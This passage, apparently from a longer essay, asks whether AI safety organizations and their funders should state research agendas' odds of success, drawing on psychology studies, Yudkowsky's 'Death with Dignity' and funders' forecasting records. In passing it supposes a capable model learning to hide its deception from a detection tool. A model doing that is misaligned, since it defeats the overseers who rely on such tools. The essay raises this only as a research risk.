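An organization might want to hide low odds even if it were not seeking a grant. Its leaders may worry that researchers who hear "10%" will work less hard or leave, that good candidates will apply elsewhere, and that donors will prefer someone more hopeful. If they are right, publishing the odds would make success less likely. The evidence is different for effort, recruitment and donations, so publishing might reduce one without reducing the others.

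### Does optimism improve the work?

Most people think publishing low odds hurts morale, staffing and donations. *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism* (Tenney, Logg and Moore, 2015) found that people recommend more optimism to someone carrying out a decision than to someone still making one, and then tested whether optimism improves results as much as people expect.

In the first test, 102 online participants took a short practice quiz in which they guessed people's ages from photographs. The researchers then told some of them, chosen at random, that they would probably get 70% right on the real test, and told the others 30%. The first group then predicted a score of 66% and the second 44%. Everyone guessed ten more ages, with a chance of a $50 bonus for each correct answer. Another 48 people learned how the experiment worked and estimated each group's score. Later experiments used maths problems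 and *Where's Waldo?* puzzles, in which people search a crowded drawing for one character.

| Task | Actual score: optimists | Actual score: pessimists | Predicted score: optimists | Predicted score: pessimists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing ages | 42.7% | 39.4% | 60.7% | 46.5% |
| Maths, online | 45.3% | 44.0% | 67.3% | 54.9% |
| Maths, in person | 54.4% | 54.0% | 75.6% | 46.7% |
| Finding Waldo (out of 12) | 5.57 | 5.29 | 8.14 | 6.08 |

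The optimists' and pessimists' actual scores showed no statistically significant differences, but the predictors expected large differences every time. In one further maths experiment, the pessimists did better, probably because they happened to be slightly better at maths.

Optimism did make people more persistent. Participants could give up on any Waldo puzzle, and the optimists spent 15.0 minutes on the test, about a fifth longer than the pessimists' 12.4. The optimists also found 0.28 more Waldos on average. With roughly 155 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 fewer Waldos to 0.8 more, so the experiment doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

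These tasks took minutes, while a research agenda takes years, so persistence could matter much more in research. A team that gives up in the third year may get nothing for the first two. The Psychologist, a British magazine, also cautioned that the results don't show that optimism is useless as a general approach to life. On the other hand, unlike a person looking for Waldo, who knows he is somewhere in the picture, a researcher may be looking for something that isn't there, in which case persistence is a waste.

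The experiments also changed people's confidence in their own ability, which is different from confidence in a project. A researcher at ARC can accept that ARC's agenda has a 10% chance of success and still expect to be very good at the job.

Researchers have to decide every few months whether to continue, change direction or stop, and they need accurate odds each time. If optimism helps only after a decision has been made, an organization might try to forget the odds once it has chosen an agenda, but it would then lack them for these later decisions.

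### Founders who expected to fail

Supporters of candour sometimes point to successful companies whose founders expected to fail. Jeff Bezos has often recalled telling Amazon's first investors that there was a 70% chance they would lose their money. Elon Musk has said that he gave SpaceX about a 10% chance of success at the start. Musk supplied most of SpaceX's early money himself, so his example shows that a person can work hard on a long shot but is little evidence of whether others will fund one. Both men also described their early doubts knowing that they had succeeded.

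The larger problem is that people remember these two companies because they survived. Suppose 1,000 founders candidly tell investors that they have a 10% chance of success, 200 of them raise enough money to start, and 20 succeed. Another 1,000 founders with equally good ideas promise success, 400 raise the money, and 40 succeed. Candour has halved the number of companies that get started, but each of the 20 candid winners can truthfully say that low odds didn't stop investors from investing. Nobody can measure this effect without knowing about the 800 candid founders who never got started, and nobody interviews those founders.

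Unlike donors, startup investors also have a financial reason to accept low odds. If Amazon had a 30% chance of returning 50 times the investment, the expected return was 15 times, and an investor could spread the risk over many companies. Donors to a safety organization don't get their money back, so to accept low odds they have to care about the expected benefit to other people, and some may care more about having backed something that worked.

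### "Death with Dignity"

The best-known statement of very low odds from within AI safety is Yudkowsky's essay "Death with Dignity", which he published on April 1, 2022, as an announcement of a new strategy for MIRI. The title was a joke, but most of the essay was serious. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment and that MIRI at least knew it had failed. He thought the chance of survival was so low that "doubling our chances of survival will only take them from 0% to 0%".

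Yudkowsky knew that this might demoralize people, and he wrote the essay partly to prevent that. He suggested that they stop working for survival, which they probably wouldn't achieve, and work for "dignity", which he defined as an improvement in the log-odds of survival. On that scale, doubling a minute chance of survival counts as much as doubling a larger one, as long as both are small. People could therefore make real progress every year without pretending that humanity would probably survive.

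*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* restates the problem Eliezer Yudkowsky was trying to solve, which is that people who care about humanity's survival but see no decent chance of it often do nothing instead of what would help most. They may become depressed, or take a well-paid job and enjoy the time they have left.

Yudkowsky said he had fought hardest when the chance of survival seemed to be around 50%, had burned himself out to some degree, and was now taking some time off and trying a little less hard. This needn't be a failure of morale, because the same work can achieve much less when the odds are very low. A project that improves the odds by a tenth raises a 50% chance of survival to 52.4%, but a 1% chance to only 1.1%. If the odds really are that low, people can reasonably save some of their energy for a time when it would achieve more, or spend it on something else.

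Readers of the essay reacted in opposite ways. One said that adopting the goal of dying with dignity would be "tantamount to giving up", and doubted that anyone with that goal would fight as hard. Another was in tears, and guessed that thoughts of doom were badly hurting 10–40% of AI researchers. But several people said the essay had made them want to help. One had concluded that the experts had no workable plan, and set aside four days to see whether he could make progress on alignment himself. Another decided that the problem couldn't be left to experts, and a third was reorganizing their life around it.

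Replies under an essay are weak evidence of its overall effect. People who lost hope and left the field were unlikely to report it there, and it is easy to promise to start work on alignment without doing so. Nobody appears to have counted how many people joined or left the field because of the essay.

There is one second-hand report about an established researcher. In the discussion of *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, its author described talking to a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan would fail. The author was sure the effect was real but unsure how large it was.

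The reply's author accepted, for the sake of argument, that humanity was very likely doomed, but objected to the way Yudkowsky had put it. The author borrowed an idea from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly should work out which unlikely draws could still win the game (the "outs") and plan for one of them. The author thought this was the same strategy as Yudkowsky's, but found it much more motivating because it was about playing instead of dying. If people can feel so differently about the same odds, some of the harm to morale must come from the wording, which an organization can change without changing its number.

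Other readers worried that the new wording could mislead people. Magic players can often work out exactly which cards would save them, but nobody has a complete list of the ways humanity might survive. People who wrongly think they have found the only way may take reckless risks for it and spoil other chances they hadn't noticed.

A climate activist said that members of their group had become so depressed about the climate that it threatened the group's work. The group responded with training, events and teams devoted to mental health. The activist said that this was working, and that optimism had turned out not to be needed for "the kind of hope that drives action". This is one person's account, but it suggests that an organization with bad odds has ways to help its staff other than hiding the odds.

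### Low odds in a job advertisement

ARC also stated low odds, but it did so while recruiting. In its 2026 announcement, Christiano gave ARC's agenda a 10% chance of success and, in the same passage, called the next few years there an exceptional opportunity.

He could do this more easily than Yudkowsky because the two men were talking about different events. Christiano's 10% is the chance that one backup plan works, so ARC can fail without a catastrophe. Yudkowsky was describing everyone's chance of survival, so a recruit who believed him could not hope that somebody else would succeed. A 10% chance of greatly reducing the risk of a takeover is a good reason to take a job, and a much better one than a chance that still rounds to zero after years of work.

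No public evidence shows how the 10% estimate affected applications to ARC. Even if ARC published the number of applicants, that would not show the effect, because many might have applied to work with Christiano. An organization could test the effect by randomly sending people a job advertisement either with or without the odds, but few have a large enough audience. If one sent each version to 1,000 people and received 40 applications without the odds and 30 with them, the difference could easily be due to chance.

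MIRI announced new staff in four newsletters between April and September 2024, with another hire to follow in December, and had enough money for about two years. So an organization can call an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" and still recruit staff. But MIRI had moved by then from technical research towards policy and public communication, and people who want to stop AI development may join because they agree that alignment research is failing. A research organization that needs people to believe in its agenda might find hiring harder.

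### Donors and trust

MIRI was still asking for donations a year later. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), someone replying on MIRI's behalf admitted that its past work was little help to outsiders evaluating its next projects, because it intended to try things it had never tried. That is unusually frank for a fundraiser, but it doesn't show whether frankness raised or lowered donations.

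A field experiment by Karlan and Wood (2017), *The Effect of Effectiveness*, offers better evidence about how donors respond to analytical information. It tested a charity's fundraising letters, all of which told the story of one person the charity had helped. Some also described scientific evidence that its programme worked. On average, adding the evidence changed neither how many people gave nor how much they gave. But previous large donors became more likely to give, and gave more, while previous small donors became less likely to give. Karlan and Wood suggest that some donors want to achieve as much as possible, and others give for the warm feeling, which analysis may spoil.

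If published odds had the same effect, most safety organizations could afford the lost donations, since they get most of their money from a few large funders. Suppose an organization receives 90% of its budget from large funders and 10% from small donors. If the small donors gave 20% less, it would lose 2% of its budget, and the large funders could make that up by giving 2.2% more. An organization that depended on small donors would lose a larger share of its budget. However, Karlan and Wood's letters gave donors evidence that a programme worked. The small donors who were put off by that might react even worse to a 90% chance of failure, and large donors might not like it either.

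*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) describes 11 studies in which 4,806 people forecast uncertain events, such as the results of sports matches, after receiving advice. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave a probability or a range, or who said that one outcome was more likely than another. When choosing between two advisers, they more often picked the one whose advice was uncertain.

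The wording mattered here too. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, participants disliked hearing an adviser who seemed confident add "probably". INSEAD Knowledge's *Can Advisors Afford to Give Uncertain Advice?* reports that they preferred probabilities such as 73% or 85% to ones near 50%, which they found less informative. In a larger follow-up of 12 studies with 17,615 people, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) gave some participants only an adviser's best guess and others the same guess with a range. In 11 of the 12 studies, people were at least as likely to follow the advice when it included the range.

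These results suggest that an organization should write "we give this a 10% chance" rather than "we aren't sure this will work". They can't show that donors will fund work with a 10% chance of success. The advisers were predicting events they had no part in, so a low probability was just useful information. Donors may trust a safety organization more for saying that its own work has a 10% chance, and still give their money to somebody else.

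Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, measured trust more directly. In their first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about UK unemployment, the number of tigers in India or global warming. One version of the unemployment text gave only an estimate of 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another added a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third said there was some uncertainty and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". Readers then rated their trust from 1 to 7.

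| What the text contained | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The estimate and a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The estimate and a verbal warning | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range caused no statistically significant loss of trust in the number or the writers. The verbal warning reduced trust in both, although its effect on trust in the writers disappeared in the second experiment. Across all five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, the losses of trust were small and came mostly from verbal warnings. AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* concluded that it is fine to give the public numerical uncertainty, because people become less sure of the number, as they should, without losing trust in its source.

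Unemployment figures describe the present, though, and a range of about 5% either way is narrow. An organization that puts its odds between 2% and 30% is admitting that it knows much less. Van der Bles and colleagues also note that people are generally averse to uncertainty when they make decisions about the future, as donors do.

### What high odds cost

An organization that protects morale by telling staff the odds are high may find it harder to stop. In the earlier stopping-rule example, successful agendas pass a test 80% of the time and failing ones 30%. Suppose the true odds of success are 10%, but the organization has persuaded its staff that they are 40%, and everyone agrees to stop if the odds fall below 10%.

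| | Staff who start at 10% | Staff who start at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| After failing one test | 3% | 16% |
| After failing a second, similar test | 1% | 5% |

The accurate team stops after the first failure. The optimistic team reasons just as carefully, but because its starting estimate was inflated, it continues until the second failure, which could take another two years. If its staff are as persistent as the optimists who were looking for Waldo, they may continue even longer.

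Tenney and colleagues list other harms of optimism that psychologists have found. Overly optimistic entrepreneurs lose a great deal of money on businesses that fail. More optimistic people are more likely to be disappointed, and people tend to be better off when they give up an unreachable goal. A researcher who expected to succeed may therefore take failure much harder than one who joined knowing that failure was likely.

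Disappointment can cancel out what an organization gained by exaggerating. For example, an organization that offers jobs to 20 people might hire 16 if it says its odds of success are 40%, but only 12 if it gives the true figure of 10%. Two years later, a failed test makes the true odds obvious. If six of the 16 then leave because they feel misled, and one of the 12 leaves for other reasons, the organization would have 10 researchers left after exaggerating and 11 after being candid. If only two of the 16 left, it would still have more researchers after exaggerating. How many would leave in practice is unknown, but those who felt misled would probably also warn others.

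In "Death with Dignity", Yudkowsky imagined someone proposing to lie about how much hope there was, to gain resources and keep everyone calm until an unexpected opportunity appeared. He answered that the liars would then need other people's help to use the opportunity, but would have given those people every reason not to believe them. A safety organization could have the same problem if it told its supporters for years that the research was going well and then ever had to warn that an AI system was dangerous.

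## What funders ask for and what they do with the answers

Even if being candid about low odds does an organization no harm, the odds improve funding decisions only when funders ask for them and use them. Science funders have been choosing between risky projects for much longer than AI safety funders have, and they mostly ask for descriptions of risk rather than numerical odds.

### The questions DARPA asks

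George Heilmeier, who directed the US military research agency DARPA from 1975 to 1977, wrote a list of questions for judging proposed research. Every DARPA programme still begins with answers to them, according to DARPA's *Structured for innovation*. There are eight, paraphrased here from DARPA's *The Heilmeier Catechism*:

1. What are you trying to do, in plain language?
2. How do people do it today, and where does current practice fall short?
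3. What is new about your approach, and why should it succeed?
4. Who would care, and what difference would success make?
5. What are the risks?
6. What will it cost?
7. How long will it take?
8. Which mid-term and final "exams" will show whether it has worked?

If the organization building the deception detector applied to DARPA, it could answer every question honestly without giving a probability. It might name as the main risk a capable model learning to hide its deception from the tool, and propose an exam in which the tool has to find deceptions planted by testers. DARPA's staff would have to decide for themselves whether the chance of passing was closer to 5% or 60%.

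ARPA-H (2024), a US health research agency modelled on DARPA, uses the same questions and adds others, including one about how everyone will get access to the results. It doesn't ask for a probability in its version of the eight questions either.

### Why review panels avoid long shots

A funder can ask about risk and still avoid it. Azoulay and Greenblatt studied more than 100,000 grants made between 1980 and 2015 by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, and found that riskier grants were renewed less often. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?* (2025), they measured risk in four ways: extreme results, disruption of the field, a change of direction by the investigator, and work that stood out from what others in the field were doing. The finding held for all four, so it doesn't depend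 on one debatable definition of risk. The panels may still have refused some renewals for good reasons that the data don't capture.

Part of the problem may be how agencies combine reviews. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader point out in *Choose Your Moments* that agencies typically average the reviewers' scores, and that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ones. Suppose four reviewers score two proposals out of 10. All four give the safe proposal a 7. Two give the unusual one a 9 and two give it a 3, so it averages 6 and loses. But if each extra point stands for twice the impact, the same scores favour the unusual proposal, which is worth (512 + 512 + 8 + 8)/4 = 260 units, compared with 2⁷ = 128 for the safe one.

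Agencies have also set up separate programmes for risky work. Only 4.9% of applications for one of the best known, the NIH's Pioneer Award, succeeded between 2017 and 2021, according to Stephan and Franzoni (2023). They also report that the NIH's exploratory grants had a slightly lower success rate than its standard ones. A scientist with a risky idea may therefore have no better chance of funding in a programme designed for such ideas than in a standard one.

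The European Research Council took "high risk/high gain" as its motto when the EU founded it in 2007. It has asked reviewers to judge whether an approach is feasible, bearing in mind how risky the research is. This discourages them from rejecting a project just because it is difficult, but each reviewer has to decide how much difficulty to accept.

The timing of a funder's review may matter too. Before a project starts, reviewers can only guess how its results will change their beliefs, while afterwards they can look at the results. *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (2021) models both arrangements and concludes that scientists take more risks when reviewers judge finished work. A risky project that most reviewers would have dismissed can impress them once it works. Safety funders can reward finished work with prizes, as ARC did in its estimation contest, but a prize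 doesn't pay researchers during the years before they succeed.

Some proposals are hard to judge because nobody knows the odds. Franzoni (2022), in *Uncertainty and risk-taking in science*, distinguishes high-risk research from research whose evaluation involves radical uncertainty. If four reviewers all give an agenda a 10% chance, the risk is fairly well understood. If they say 1%, 2%, 7% and 30%, the average is still 10%, but the funder should find out why they disagree before relying on it. Theoretical safety agendas such as ARC's probably resemble the second case.

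### A trial of forecasts in peer review

The Good Science Project compares the usual review scores to a weather forecast that gives the chance of rain as "a 7", which wouldn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Franzoni and Stephan have proposed that reviewers give probabilities instead. *Risk and Reward in Peer Review* (Wu, 2023) describes a version in which reviewers consider what a project might achieve, how likely each outcome is and how valuable it would be.

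In autumn 2023 the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organization, tried this with Metaculus, a forecasting website. *Predicting Progress* (Wu, 2024) reports on the pilot, which used five proposals for new life-science organizations. Reviewers had to assume that each would receive $50 million over five years. The organizers worked with the people behind each proposal to define two milestones, one they were confident of reaching and one more ambitious.

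Three to six experts reviewed each proposal, and 19 experts in total finished their reviews. They estimated the chance that the organization would reach each milestone before 2031 if it received funding by 2025. They also predicted each milestone's scientific and social impact from 1 to 10, with each extra point meaning twice the impact. As a guide, the organizers told them that other life scientists had rated the average standard NIH grant about 5 for scientific impact and 3 for social impact.

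| Proposal | Chance of milestone 1 | Chance of milestone 2 | Scientific impact (1, 2) | Social impact (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 41% | 7.8, 8.2 | 7.4, 8.3 |
| 2 | 88% | 36% | 6.4, 8.2 | 3.7, 7.6 |
| 3 | 68% | 34% | 7.1, 8.2 | 6.5, 7.5 |
| 4 | 72% | 47% | 6.6, 7.1 | 3.9, 4.2 |
| 5 | 55% | 40% | 7.1, 6.7 | 2.4, 2.3 |

These numbers let a funder calculate where a proposal's value comes from. In the second proposal, the ambitious milestone builds on the easier one. Converting the average scores into units of impact makes the first milestone worth about 49 units and both together about 246. The expected value is

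0.88 × 49 + 0.36 × (246 − 49) ≈ 43 + 71 = 114.

More than 60% of the expected value comes from a milestone the organization would probably miss. A panel that rated only feasibility would have overlooked this.

When a method is written down, readers can also correct its errors. Wu's formula for two independent milestones mistakenly subtracts the value of reaching both. With the fifth proposal's average scores, this error would reduce the expected value from 61 units to 34.

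Reviewers liked having to consider feasibility and impact separately. One remarked that people who doubt a project will succeed often rate its impact lower too. Several said numbers made their judgements more explicit. Others felt they were guessing, mainly because the proposals were only two to four pages long and gave few details of the methods. They also wanted clearer guidance on what counted as social impact.

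The wording of the milestones was a more serious problem. One proposal promised to screen a large library of genes and "publish promising new interactions", and a reviewer complained that vague goals like this made success too easy to claim. A loosely read goal is more likely to be met but less valuable, so reviewers didn't know whether to forecast the loose or the strict reading. Wu concluded that applicants shouldn't define their milestones alone. A safety funder that asked for odds would need the same precaution.

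The pilot had no comparison group. The federation also had no money to give, so the forecasts can be checked for accuracy only if someone else funds the projects. Wu suggests that agencies collect forecasts in some of their normal reviews but not use them to make decisions. The agencies could then see which proposals the forecasts would have favoured, and later check how accurate the forecasts were for the funded projects. A safety funder could do the same.

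### Funders who expect most grants to fail

Some philanthropists expect many of their grants to fail. In his 2016 essay "Hits-based Giving", Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, argued that a few enormous successes may produce most of a funder's impact and make up for many failures. He was willing to support work that was more than 90% likely to fail if the expected benefit was large enough. A funder like this would not reject a research agenda just because its stated odds of success were 10%.

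The approach makes the funder hard to judge. A funder that makes 20 grants, each with an independent 5% chance of success, has a 36% chance of seeing them all fail, even if it chose them well. It therefore needs some earlier sign of whether its judgement is good.

Open Philanthropy began recording numerical forecasts in early 2016 to make explicit the predictions already implicit in its decisions and check them later (Open Philanthropy, *Internal Forecasts*). It published some of them, including an estimate that one campaign it supported had a 20% chance of success (Muehlhauser 2016, *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts*). So a funder can publish odds for a project when the grantee doesn't, although a campaign's result is usually much easier to see than a safety agenda's.

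Muehlhauser admitted that the organization was then encouraging predictions without doing much to make sure anyone could score them. He also arranged calibration training for staff, in which people answer factual questions, say how confident they are and see how often they were right. He thought people could learn calibration in a few hours.

### How accurate Open Philanthropy's forecasts were

By March 2022, Open Philanthropy's staff had made 2,850 predictions about their grants, of which 1,345 had come due. Staff had scored 743 of those as true or false. Another 487 were still unscored, mainly because staff usually waited until a grant came up for renewal. They had given up on assessing the other 115, some because the wording was too vague and others because checking would have taken too long.

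Many of the predictions were about ordinary progress, such as whether a grantee would hire two senior staff within nine months. Others were about people's opinions, such as whether a trusted expert would call the work "very good" or whether Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant. The next table shows the results Prieto published.

| Stated probability | Scored predictions | Came true |
|---|---|---|
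| 10% or less | 44 | 11% |
| Over 10%, up to 20% | 42 | 24% |
| Over 20%, up to 30% | 73 | 27% |
| Over 30%, up to 40% | 60 | 40% |
| Over 40%, up to 50% | 151 | 46% |
| Over 50%, up to 60% | 100 | 64% |
| Over 60%, up to 70% | 130 | 66% |
| Over 70%, up to 80% | 94 | 69% |
| Over 80%, up to 90% | 41 | 83% |
| Over 90% | 8 | 63% |

Staff were well calibrated except when they were more than 90% confident. They made only eight such predictions, and five came true. By Prieto's method, the true success rate could be anywhere from 35% to 83%, so staff were probably overconfident at that level, but eight predictions are too few to show by how much.

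The staff's forecasts had a mean Brier score of 0.217, where lower is better and always saying 50% would score 0.25. Poor calibration added only 0.004 to the score, but discrimination, the ability to tell events that will happen from those that won't, lowered it by only 0.037 out of a possible 0.25. Muehlhauser suspected that people can become calibrated by reflecting on the limits of their knowledge, but that discrimination requires research into each question. Staff made most of their forecasts in seconds or minutes.

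Clinical investigators had the opposite problem. Their forecasts of trial results were badly calibrated, but their ability to tell likely successes from likely failures lowered their Brier score by about 0.06. The comparison is rough because the two groups were predicting very different events, but it fits the expectation that insiders know more about their project and funders are more realistic about it. A funder with both kinds of forecast could use an applicant's forecasts to see which of the applicant's projects are most promising, and its own record to decide how far to lower the applicant's numbers.

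Open Philanthropy's record is weak evidence of whether leaders of safety organizations can forecast their own success. Its staff were judging other people's work, and about half of their predictions were for two years ahead or less, while only 13% were for four years or more. The longer forecasts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but staff chose what to predict and may have avoided distant events that seemed too uncertain. They also usually scored their own predictions.

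It is also unclear how much the forecasts affected grants. In *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, slides for a June 2022 workshop, Prieto (2022) said that some colleagues doubted the value of writing predictions, partly because the predictions seemed disconnected from decisions. Accuracy did not appear to be improving over time. Prieto was also "very scared" that staff would game the scores, perhaps without realizing it, if they began to matter.

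Outside forecasters could reduce that danger, but Prieto pointed out that grants involve confidential information, that outsiders would need long conversations with staff to understand the grants, and that grantees might resent demands for evidence. A good score also doesn't prove that a funder makes good decisions, because the Brier score gives every prediction equal weight. Someone who correctly predicts nine new hires but misjudges the one experiment that matters will still score well.

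Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, reports that its grantmakers still often predict the results of grants. It appears not to have published a newer review of how accurate these predictions are. In March 2026 it closed its Forecasting Fund, which had supported forecasting research and tools, but it still pays for some forecasting work through other funds.

### GiveWell's public forecasts

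GiveWell, which recommends grants to global health programmes, publishes forecasts on the page for each grant. *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) reviews the 660 forecasts GiveWell made from 2021 to 2023, of which 198 had results. GiveWell had slightly overestimated the chances of events it considered likely and slightly underestimated the chances of those it considered unlikely. For example, its forecasts between 10% and 20% averaged 17%, but 25% of those events happened.

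GiveWell said it mainly learned how to make forecasting useful for its researchers. It also found that both its staff and its grantees were often too optimistic about timelines. Some of its forecasts were about its own future analysis, which it didn't finish on time. In January 2022, for example, it gave a 60% chance that by April 2023 it would estimate a water treatment programme to be at least six to eight times as cost-effective as giving people cash, but by then it didn't have enough new data to update its estimate. A safety funder could make a similar mistake by forecasting that "our advisers will consider this a breakthrough by 2028" without arranging for any adviser to review the work.

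GiveWell also invited the public to forecast some of its questions on Metaculus, with $2,250 in prizes for the most insightful comments. It later reported that commenters had used types of information its staff hadn't seen before and had criticized its approach. Funders may find such comments more useful than the outsiders' probabilities.

GiveWell can also compare its expectations with a grant's actual benefits. It reviewed its first $17 million grant to New Incentives, which gives small payments to caregivers whose children get vaccinated, and concluded that the programme had been about twice as cost-effective as it first estimated. The programme had reached roughly twice as many children as expected, at about half the cost per child. GiveWell treats such underestimates as errors because they can lead it to give a good programme too little money. In the webinar *Looking Back to Give Better*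 (2026), GiveWell acknowledged that it had not always done these reviews as well as it should.

AI safety funders can copy the practice of publishing forecasts more easily than they can copy these reviews, because nobody can count prevented AI takeovers the way GiveWell can count vaccinated children and estimate the lives saved.

### How funders have judged AI safety work

Open Philanthropy published unusually detailed reasons for its early grants to MIRI. In 2016 it asked its technical advisers and several outside researchers to review MIRI's papers. Many of the reviewers were unimpressed, and it gave MIRI $500,000, less than it might have given after better reviews. In 2017 it gave $3.75 million over three years, partly because a respected machine-learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction.

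These reviewers judged the quality and relevance of the research, which is easier than forecasting whether it will help align advanced AI. Logical induction could be excellent mathematics and still contribute little to safety. If each reviewer had also estimated the chance that MIRI's approach would eventually work, Open Philanthropy could have seen whether the enthusiastic reviewer expected much more progress on alignment than the others or just admired the result. It could also have revisited those estimates in 2020, when MIRI announced that its newer research push had largely failed.

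The Long-Term Future Fund makes many smaller grants to individuals and projects. In 2021 an outside researcher, Nuño Sempere, reviewed 23 grants it made in 2018 and 2019 and sorted them by whether they had been as successful as hoped. He was too uncertain to judge roughly a quarter of them. Such judgments also depend on what the fund had hoped for, which a forecast written when it made each grant would have recorded.

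### What applicants have to write

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is the clearest recent example of what a safety funder asks for. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed first-stage applicants 500 words to explain the problem and their solution, 500 for deliverables and a timeline, and 200 for the budget. Reviewers judged whether each proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team was likely to deliver. To show that a plan was feasible, applicants had to set realistic goals and consider risks and ways to reduce them.

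In the guidance, the institute does not ask for a probability of success. It relies on milestones instead. It normally pays grantees monthly, after they have spent the money, and only if they submit reports based on their milestones. At the end of the grant, it checks whether they achieved the agreed outcomes.

The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications and shortlisted 101, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Its staff helped the shortlisted applicants improve their theories of change, plans and budgets before expert reviewers assessed the full proposals. Sixty received money, about one in 13 applicants. With so much competition, an applicant asked for odds of success at the first stage would have had a strong reason to inflate them. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now lists the programme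 as closed and says a similar one is unlikely in 2026.

Other funders ask about parts of the calculation. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI TA1.1 Proposal Guidelines* (2024), which covered one strand of the programme, required applicants to explain why no other person or team could do the project more effectively, which is a question about counterfactual impact. Manifund, which hosts public grant applications, asks applicants to describe the most likely causes and consequences of failure. An applicant can answer either question without revealing whether failure is likely.

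No major AI safety funder appears to require applicants to state the odds that their research agenda will succeed, and application forms seldom include the question. Some funders may ask in conversation, and some, such as Coefficient Giving, make their own forecasts.

### Decisions in weeks

Funders now have less time to work out the odds themselves. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that its commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million. Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It approved $10 million for a new institute 12 days after the first conversation, and Resolution secured its $160 million grant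 in six weeks.

Speed is useful when powerful AI may be only a few years away, and Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its impact. Smaller funders are also trying to save applicants time. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) describes a fund that supports work on how countries other than the US and China can make AI safer. An initial application to the fund should take under an hour.

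Asking for the odds would hardly slow a funder down, since an applicant who has already thought about them can write them down in a few minutes, but checking them takes longer. An investigator with only two weeks and no time to consult other experts may use an applicant's estimate of 40% in the decision without checking it. The less time a funder spends on an investigation, the more it needs a record of how accurate the applicant's earlier forecasts were.

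The institute could start building one without using any odds to choose grants. If the Alignment Project had asked its 60 grantees, after approving their money, for the probability of achieving each of three deliverables, it would have collected 180 forecasts in one round, almost as many as GiveWell had been able to check after three years. Scoring them would take hardly any extra work, since the institute already checks at the end of each project whether the grantee achieved what it had agreed to. If grantees gave 60 of the deliverables a 60% chance and achieved 36 of them, Prieto's method would put the true success rate between about 49% and 70%. That would be precise enough to detect the kind of overconfidence that clinical investigators showed about recruitment, although the forecasts would cover deliverables a year or two away rather than the success of a whole agenda.
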